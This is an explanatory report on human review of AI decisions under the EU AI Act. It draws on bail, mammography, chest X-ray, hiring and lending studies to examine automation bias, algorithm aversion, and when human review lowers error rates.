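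National law already allows more automation for undisputed debts. Section 689 of the German Code of Civil Procedure permits machine processing of payment orders. If a dentist applies for an order against a patient who hasn't paid a €400 bill, the court doesn't examine whether the patient owes the money. The patient has two weeks to object, and if she does, the dispute can go to an ordinary court. If she doesn't, the dentist can obtain an enforcement order, which she has another two weeks to challenge. EU law has a similar procedure for cross-border claims under Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006, which allows an automated examination of the application and gives the debtor 30 days to oppose the order.

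These procedures fit recital 61 reasonably well if debtors receive and understand the letter, because a judge decides any claim they dispute. A debtor who spends six weeks in hospital may lose without anyone considering her case. The AI Act may not help her, since software that only checks a form against fixed rules is probably not an AI system. If a court used AI to draft the order, that system would be high-risk, according to the Commission's example.

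### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Classifying a system as high-risk assumes that its advice can affect a judge. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in a randomised trial that enrolled cases from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. After an arrest there, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signature or require a deposit of money (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, including age and past convictions, to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The officers received this advice in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

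In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those enrolled. They could calculate the recommendation even for cases where the officer never saw it.

| Recommendation and decision | Advice withheld (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release on a signature | 510 | 543 |
| Both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
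| PSA for cash bail, officer for release | 195 | 162 |
| PSA for release, officer for cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The officers agreed with the PSA in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing its advice, and showing it to them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. As with lenders and credit scores, a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which advised judges followed the PSA, but the counts show that this was the rate without advice.

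#### Did the decisions improve?

Nobody can observe whether a person who received cash bail would have committed a crime after release on a signature. Random assignment makes a comparison possible all the same. Let *p* be the share of arrestees who would offend if released on a signature, *b* the share who receive cash bail, and *m* the share whom the officer releases on a signature and who then offend. Unnecessary cash bail is then *b − (p − m)*. Adding the mistaken releases, *m*, gives the total error rate:

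*error rate = b + 2m − p*

The researchers don't know *p*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. It therefore cancels out when they subtract one error rate from the other.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in officers' decisions with the PSA's advice. The share of people given cash bail hardly changed (25.2 per cent without the advice and 25.6 per cent with it). Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the officers imposed. When the outcome measured was new crime, the study found evidence that the officers did better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that weight, the comparison is inconclusive. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the officers, but it dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to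 current models.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. The advice changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, release on a signature fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Yet 28 per cent of all arrestees in the group with advice committed a new crime, against 27 per cent in the group without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

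The researchers suggest two likely reasons. The PSA was poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. They also estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrestees, so even a perfect score would have had little effect on the rest.

### What carries over to European courts

The trial provides little evidence on whether a similar risk score would be lawful or useful in Europe. Criminal courts also count as law enforcement authorities under the Commission's draft, so a score for reoffending could fall under another entry in Annex III. The Act prohibits some predictions of crime, including those based solely on profiling. The PSA was also meant to improve decisions about cash bail, which European courts use much less than US courts do.

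The method is easier to apply elsewhere than the result. A court can randomise whether judges see advice while leaving every decision to them. In Stuttgart, success would be hard to measure. Researchers can find out whether an arrestee returned to court, but no later event shows whether a car buyer deserved €500. They could at least check OLGA's mileage figures against the documents and arrange blind second reviews like the bank's.

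Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence, most of it from the United States, that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence even declined over time. The same may not hold for OLGA. The officers in Dane County could form their own view within minutes from the arrested person's hearing. A judge in Stuttgart would have to search up to 180 pages to do so, and the court introduced OLGA to spare judges that work.

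## Diagnostic and triage systems in hospitals

A radiologist can often check a program's reading of an X-ray in a minute or two, while a judge may need hours to check what OLGA extracted from an appeal. Researchers have also tested human review on a far larger scale in hospitals than in courts, including in one trial with more than 100,000 women. The AI Act also classifies clinical systems on a different basis from court systems. Most clinical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device (Article 6(1)), not because Annex III lists its use.

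### The medical device route

The device route depends on whether one of the laws in Annex I requires a *notified body* to assess the product. A notified body is a third party that a member state has authorised to check products before they go on sale. The laws in Annex I include the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a parallel regulation on laboratory tests of samples such as blood.

Rule 11 of the MDR places software in class IIa or higher if it provides information that doctors use to diagnose or treat patients. This includes software that makes no decisions, such as a tool that outlines a possible tumour for a radiologist. Every device in those classes needs a notified body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's note, concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are therefore high-risk. The main exception is a narrow group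 of low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves.

The duties for devices start in August 2028, eight months later than those for Annex III systems. Device makers can't use the Article 6(3) exemption. A program that only measures the width of an artery performs a narrow task, but it remains high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to operate no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. This doesn't help makers of stand-alone diagnostic software, because the software is itself the product.

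### What patients lose under this route

Like a bank, a hospital that uses a high-risk device must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. But several of the Act's rights and safeguards for individuals apply only to Annex III systems.

| Rule | Diagnostic device outside Annex III | Emergency triage system under Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Yes | Yes |
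| Telling patients about the system (Article 26(11)) | No | Yes, if it makes or assists decisions about them |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | No | Yes, for public hospitals and private ones providing public services |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | No | Yes, if the decision has significant adverse effects |

If an AI system and a radiologist both miss a tumour on a woman's mammogram, she has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role. A man whom an AI system placed at the back of the queue in an emergency department could ask for that explanation, even if he waited only two hours longer as a result.

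One defence of this difference is that a notified body has checked the device's safety and patients already have rights to information under medical law. But that body did not check how this hospital used the device on this woman. The GDPR gives her access to her health data, but she can demand information about the system's logic only if the decision was solely automated. A hospital could voluntarily tell all its patients about diagnostic AI at little cost.

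### Healthcare uses in Annex III

Three entries in Annex III concern healthcare: public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for essential services (point 5(a)), risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance (point 5(c)), and emergency calls, dispatch and patient triage (point 5(d)).

The European Commission gives several examples under point 5(a) in which nobody makes a diagnosis. A system that distributes a limited number of home-care hours among people who are all eligible is high-risk, because its ranking affects who gets care. A system that recommends which healthcare applications an outside body should examine in depth is also high-risk, even if a case handler decides whether to forward them. Point 5(a) also covers a private company that does this work for a public authority, since it acts on the authority's behalf.

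In another pair of examples, about cancer screening, a system that invites women to mammograms and checks their eligibility is high-risk, while one that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside point 5(a), provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. That condition is hard to meet. If a clinic has 500 appointments and the system identifies 800 women, the clinic has to choose among them, and the system's list is the obvious place to start.

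Under point 5(c), an insurer's system that sets the premium for a 52-year-old with diabetes is high-risk. Hospitals seldom use such systems, but the insurer's system may use a hospital's diagnosis as data.

Emergency triage can involve both routes. Many hospitals use software that moves brain scans with signs of a stroke to the top of the radiologist's list. This software will usually be high-risk anyway because it is a device that informs diagnosis. The patient rights in the right-hand column of the table apply only if it is also an "emergency healthcare patient triage system" under point 5(d). It probably is if it reorders emergency patients' scans, because a lower position means a later diagnosis. If it sorts only routine outpatient scans, point 5(d) doesn't cover it.

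### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act?

Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so the full set of high-risk rules applies to them. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, and Article 26 is not among them.

Industry wanted all the requirements to be in device law, and Parliament proposed moving devices to Section B during the negotiations on the July amendments. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful duties. On 7 May, Council and Parliament agreed to move only machinery. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, said in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it was disappointed with the result.

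Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from the association of notified bodies, argues that the choice of section makes no difference to what developers must do. In Section B, the same requirements would have moved into device law. That may be true for manufacturers, but device law mainly regulates the people who make and sell devices. A hospital's duty to assign trained overseers could therefore have disappeared unless legislators wrote it into another law.

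The European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit some duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already provides equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, according to the official text, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028. The Commission could therefore relieve a manufacturer of parts of Article 14, but the hospital would keep its duties under Article 26.

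A second bill could still move devices out of Section A of Annex I. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would revise the device laws and amend that annex. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* describes the May agreement as contrary to the proposal, but the agreement didn't end the bill. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's text. In September, Germany's testing organisations, which have a commercial interest in assessments, used *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* to warn against a "sector exit". Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote in December. Devices stay in Section A until Parliament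 and Council agree on a text.

### Who signs the report

The ways hospitals use imaging AI differ mainly in how many radiologists see each image. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a further discussion settles doubtful cases.

| Arrangement | Who signs | What people can override | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a second opinion | A radiologist | Every mark and score | After the patient has acted on the report |
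| AI sorts scans for one or two readers | One radiologist or two | The score, and the choice of a single reader | After the all-clear letter, since the next scan may be two years away |
| AI reports normal X-rays alone | No radiologist | The report, if someone asks for a human reading | After the doctor has sent the patient home |

The first arrangement is advisory. The second combines two modes, because a radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis, but the software alone decides that a second radiologist won't look. The first radiologist can ask a colleague for help but is unlikely to if she hasn't noticed anything.

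The third system, ChestLink, is fully automated with override. It writes final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and passes all others to a radiologist. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification for it in 2022. Oxipit begins each installation with a human-in-the-loop stage, in which radiologists check the software's reports before it starts issuing them on its own.

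The AI Act puts all of these tools in the same class, but the degree of automation matters more under medical device law. A manufacturer needs clinical evidence for the purpose it claims, and helping a radiologist is a different purpose from replacing one for normal X-rays. A hospital that let a second-opinion tool issue reports alone would breach the tool's instructions for use and could take on the manufacturer's obligations under the MDR.

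Two other laws make autonomous reporting difficult. Directive 2013/59/Euratom, on radiation protection, requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure, including the evaluation of the result. It is doubtful whether a radiologist can do that for an image nobody has opened. Under the GDPR, by the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the report could be a solely automated decision if a doctor discharges almost every patient whose X-ray the software labels normal. The hospital would then need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the decision is based on health data.

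### The MASAI trial: one reader or two

The largest randomised trial in this field, MASAI, tested the second arrangement in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the readers. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes, one radiologist read mammograms scored up to 9, and two read those scored 10.

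*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after screening found nothing, either between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

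| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was also 44 per cent lower with AI. In a programme where 100,000 mammograms a year are each read twice, that would save about 88,000 of 200,000 readings, or nearly 1,500 hours at one minute per reading.

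The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* to standard reading, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The margin was an interval cancer rate 20 per cent higher than with standard reading. The rate with AI support was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading was therefore non-inferior, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

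The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. It follows from the other figures, since 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5 per cent. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should also have fallen by about 1.4. They fell by 0.21, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the upper end of the confidence interval at 0.70. Most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms harms the patient by leading to unnecessary treatment. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers a real benefit more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Two years is too short to measure the effect on deaths.

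MASAI tested sorting and marking together, so their separate effects are unknown. The trial used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. In Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, and a hospital should check the effect before it relies on the trial.

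### PRAIM: what readers and software catch from each other

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023, and radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. Eisemann and colleagues reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Two radiologists still read every scan. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000).

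Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. They may have chosen it more often for easy scans, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. The study also didn't count interval cancers, so its results leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

PRAIM is particularly useful for judging human review because the software acted at two points. It labelled clearly normal scans before the radiologist read them. If the radiologist then judged a scan unsuspicious but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

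Radiologists also disagreed with the software in the other direction, sending 8,032 scans that it had labelled normal to a joint discussion. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. About one recall in 95 found a cancer, compared with more than one in three for the safety net. Human review thus found cancers that the software would have missed, but it also worried nearly 1,900 women who did not have cancer.

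Another advantage of the safety net is that it can't influence the radiologist's first view. A hiring tool that hides its score until the recruiter has recorded a first impression has the same advantage.

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, treated the software as an independent reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists didn't see its results, and a scan above a set risk score went to the joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Among 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, two radiologists plus AI found 269, and AI alone found 246. Even in the AI-alone comparison, radiologists discussed every scan the software had flagged before any woman was recalled.

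### Evidence on autonomous reporting

Less evidence supports letting software report alone. Plesner and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), ran the ChestLink software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink would have reported 130 as normal without a radiologist. Of these, 120 were normal and ten were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

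The published detection rates for critical X-rays, 99.8 per cent for ChestLink and 93.5 per cent for the original radiologists' reports, measure different things. ChestLink "caught" an X-ray whenever it did not clear it, and a radiologist would then have had to find the problem. The radiologists' missed findings were mostly on X-rays that they would still have to read with ChestLink in use. To judge the safety of autonomous reporting, we would need to know how many of the ten abnormal X-rays that ChestLink cleared would have been reported correctly by a radiologist.

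The saving was also modest, at about 8.5 per cent of all X-rays, though it should be greater in a general practice, where more patients are healthy. No patient's care depended on the software's report, so the study can't show what happens when a doctor relies on it.

Autonomous systems have a longer record in diabetic eye screening. In the American ACCESS trial (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate eye test read by an AI system alone or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, while only 22 per cent of the referred group completed an eye exam within six months. The trial did not test whether the software was more accurate than a specialist.

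### Automation bias and loss of skill

A radiologist's signature offers little protection if the radiologist follows the software's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists do this. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

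| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the best group got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. The readers rated images with a suggestion in view, knowing that no patient would be harmed, and the suggestions were wrong 30 per cent of the time, a deliberately high rate. The experiment doesn't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in routine screening, but it shows that a qualified person with full authority can fail to override a wrong suggestion.

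Reviewers may also get worse over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

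The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study wasn't randomised, so busier schedules or a different mix of patients could explain part of it. The result also may not apply to still images, because the study looked at a live examination, in which a doctor moves a camera and must notice things as they pass. For hospitals, the finding matters most when they have to suspend the software, because they then depend on doctors' unaided skill. Regular sessions without AI would maintain and measure that skill.

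### Should a person have to review every scan?

People who want mandatory review can point to the 20 cancers in German scans that the software had labelled normal. A doctor may know things that the image doesn't show, such as a patient's cough or a scan from another hospital. Review also gives the patient someone to question. As with a hiring tool, every hospital that uses the same version of the software makes the same mistakes until somebody reads the images.

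Opponents reply that review has disadvantages for patients too. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. Time spent on clearly normal scans is taken from doubtful ones, and a patient with a tumour may wait longer for a report. In the ACCESS trial, most of the young people went untested because they had to see a specialist.

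Review can also reduce accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave professional radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. The predictions didn't consistently improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave too little weight to the software and too much to their own first impression. Dratsch and colleagues observed the opposite mistake, in which reviewers trusted the software too much when it was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the software than to a radiologist assisted by the software.

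How far these arguments apply depends on the task. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software looks for something specific in an image. The Swedish breast-screening trial gives good grounds for using one reader instead of two on low-risk scans, but not for removing the remaining reader, because a radiologist read every scan in the trial. For chest X-rays, the Danish study justifies a supervised trial of autonomous reporting, but not yet routine use in a hospital where most patients are ill.

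Article 14 of the AI Act is better read as not requiring a person to approve each image. A hospital that used ChestLink could have radiologists read a random tenth of the reports within the hour, while most emergency patients are still in the building, and stop automatic reporting if they find that the software missed something critical. The other nine-tenths of patients would still go home based only on the software's report.

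## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI recommendations

A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to overrule the software, but a recruiter who overrules a ranking tool rarely finds out, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers studying hiring and lending have therefore used artificial tasks with a known right answer, or measured something other than correctness, such as gender balance.

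Reviewers can rely too much or too little on AI recommendations. Article 14 of the AI Act warns of over-reliance, or automation bias, but doesn't mention *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard good advice because it comes from a machine.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested both. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, and they also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

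In the summer of 2023, a total of 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. The recruiters had to hire people who would do many sums, and the bankers had to lend to people who would repay. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

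One group had no AI, the second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Each AI graded every applicant. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
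| Lending: points repaid by the chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by those the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums done by the chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums done by those the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The AI's advice didn't improve their choices, although most of them would have earned more by following it. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The table may overstate the AI's performance, since the researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants.

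The professionals didn't filter out the discrimination either. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated it just as fair. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, and the fair AI removed that preference. According to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the generic AI turned the preference into discrimination against women. The full report is less clear about gender. Its detailed analysis describes gender discrimination as reduced with either AI, and finds a bias against women mainly among male professionals. Both documents report that the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians.

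The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fits the 55 per cent but leaves out half the result. Although the professionals ignored the advice often enough to lose the benefit of its accuracy, they still followed it enough for some of its prejudice to affect their decisions. A 2024 summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article by the same group, emphasises that they followed fair and unfair systems equally.

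#### What the professionals said guided them

The team interviewed 13 volunteers afterwards. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it reflected company strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one German banker. The interviewees believed they could judge individual cases better than the AI, especially on soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They also asked for guidance on when to override it, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

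Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are. People may also not know what influenced their decisions. In the main experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants.

### CV screening with biased advice

An American experiment found much closer agreement with the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants, not specifically recruiters, to screen CVs for 16 occupations. They had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Of four equally well-qualified applicants, two had names and club memberships that suggested they were White, and two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth applicant was plainly unsuitable. The AI was simulated, so the researchers controlled which applicants it favoured.

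These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| AI advice | Share of advice favouring White applicants | Share of choices with a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

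The 90 per cent figure is easy to misread because participants had to choose three people, so it includes anyone who chose both White applicants and one other. With the severe bias, a White applicant had about a 95 per cent chance of selection, compared with about 55 per cent for a similarly qualified applicant from the other group.

The applicants were also about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment shows that an AI can decide between equally good applicants on the basis of race without most reviewers correcting it, which a rejected applicant in Europe could challenge as discrimination. It doesn't show that reviewers would pick a worse candidate on the AI's advice.

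It is hard to say why the Americans followed the AI closely when the Italian and German professionals barely did. The professionals earned money for good choices and knew whether their AI discriminated. The Americans didn't know what the study was about and worked under time pressure. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a CV database and contact suitable candidates for each vacancy. Since 2023, they have first been shown a list of 100 candidates suggested by an AI system, and they can use the list or skip it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

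The researchers calculated the share of available women whom recruiters contacted and divided it by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means women and men had equal chances of being contacted. At 0.80, recruiters contact 80 women for every 100 men if the database holds equal numbers of each.

| How the candidates were selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.70 |
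| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| – of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – of these, candidates from the recruiter's own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who reviewed the list made a more balanced selection than the AI did, but no more balanced than a manual search produced. The further improvement came from searching beyond the list. For the furniture retailer whose recruiter opens only the 40 shortlisted files, this suggests that opening other files would matter more than looking more closely at the 40.

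The study wasn't randomised. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often depending on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the recruiters found the right people, because Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs.

### What the 2024 meta-analysis found, and what has changed

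*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), was the standard reference on this question for two years. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Combining people and AI helped when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

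*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same research group, covers 1,955 comparisons and finds that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.52. Results vary greatly between studies. The loss has persisted, though it may not have grown since 2024. There had been two reasons to hope that newer systems would do better. The loss didn't appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken by themselves, and most of the earlier experiments used simple classifiers from before today's language models, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out.

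Which figure matters depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. A bank whose officers now work without AI can expect better decisions, on average, if it gives them a good advisory tool. The second figure matters more to a bank choosing between automatic decisions and human approval, because its officers may make an accurate system's decisions worse.

Averages also hide where the system fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which consultants with generative AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks within the AI's abilities than consultants without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task just beyond those abilities. A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of task apart will trust the AI on both.

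### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who reads the recommendation first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The close match between the AI's preferences and the Americans' choices looks like anchoring, but it would also appear if participants had deliberately let the AI choose between equal options. A person's own first answer can also be an anchor, as with the radiologists who gave too little weight to the software.

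How often reviewers correct errors also depends on time and effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. In many approval queues, a loan officer can confirm a refusal with one click but has to fill in a form to reverse it. This design would probably reduce corrections even if officers had plenty of time.

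Reviewers may also lack the facts they need. The European professionals saw the same six characteristics as the AI, so they could weigh them differently but had no other information to use. In the interviews, they asked for a CV or more about the applicant's circumstances. More information isn't always better, though. They also asked whether the applicant was married, and knowing that could lead to a new kind of discrimination.

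There is less evidence on blame. A German banker told the researchers that staff could depart from the AI's suggestion if they had a good justification, such as a conversation with the customer. Staff who follow the suggestion apparently don't need one. If a borrower defaults, an officer who overrode the AI's refusal has to defend that decision personally, while one who approved the loan on the AI's advice can point to the score. An employer could reduce this imbalance by asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals as well as for every override.

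### When review lowers the number of errors

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 per cent of a system's errors but also wrongly reverses 5 per cent of its correct decisions. If *e* is the system's error rate, the error rate after review is:

*0.7e + 0.05(1 − e)*

For 10,000 decisions, this gives:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
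| 2% | 200 | 60 | 490 | 630 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 475 | 825 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 1,150 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 900 | 350 | 2,450 |

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than one case in seven (about 14 per cent). Below that rate, the system makes so many correct decisions that reversing even 5 per cent of them adds more errors than the reviewer corrects.

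The break-even point is the share of correct decisions that reviewers reverse, divided by the sum of that share and the catch rate. Doubling the catch rate from 30 to 60 per cent lowers the break-even point to 7.7 per cent. Cutting wrong reversals from 5 to 1 per cent instead lowers it to 3.2 per cent. Training that only teaches reviewers to be suspicious may therefore backfire by raising wrong reversals along with the catch rate.

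If the reviewer sees only refusals, and the bank considers refusing a reliable applicant three times as bad as lending to an unreliable one, review is worthwhile once the error rate reaches about 5.3 per cent.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The calculation doesn't support going that far, because applicants are still better off with a better model, even though it makes this reviewer less useful. If the system's error rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the rate after review falls from 18 to 11.5 per cent. Even if the reviewer relaxed and stopped catching errors, the rate after review would be 14.5 per cent.

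The bank can also send reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 400 of them are among 2,000 cases it marks as uncertain. If reviewers check only those 2,000, they catch 120 errors and add 80, which leaves 460 errors, compared with 825 if they check everything. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, likewise argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

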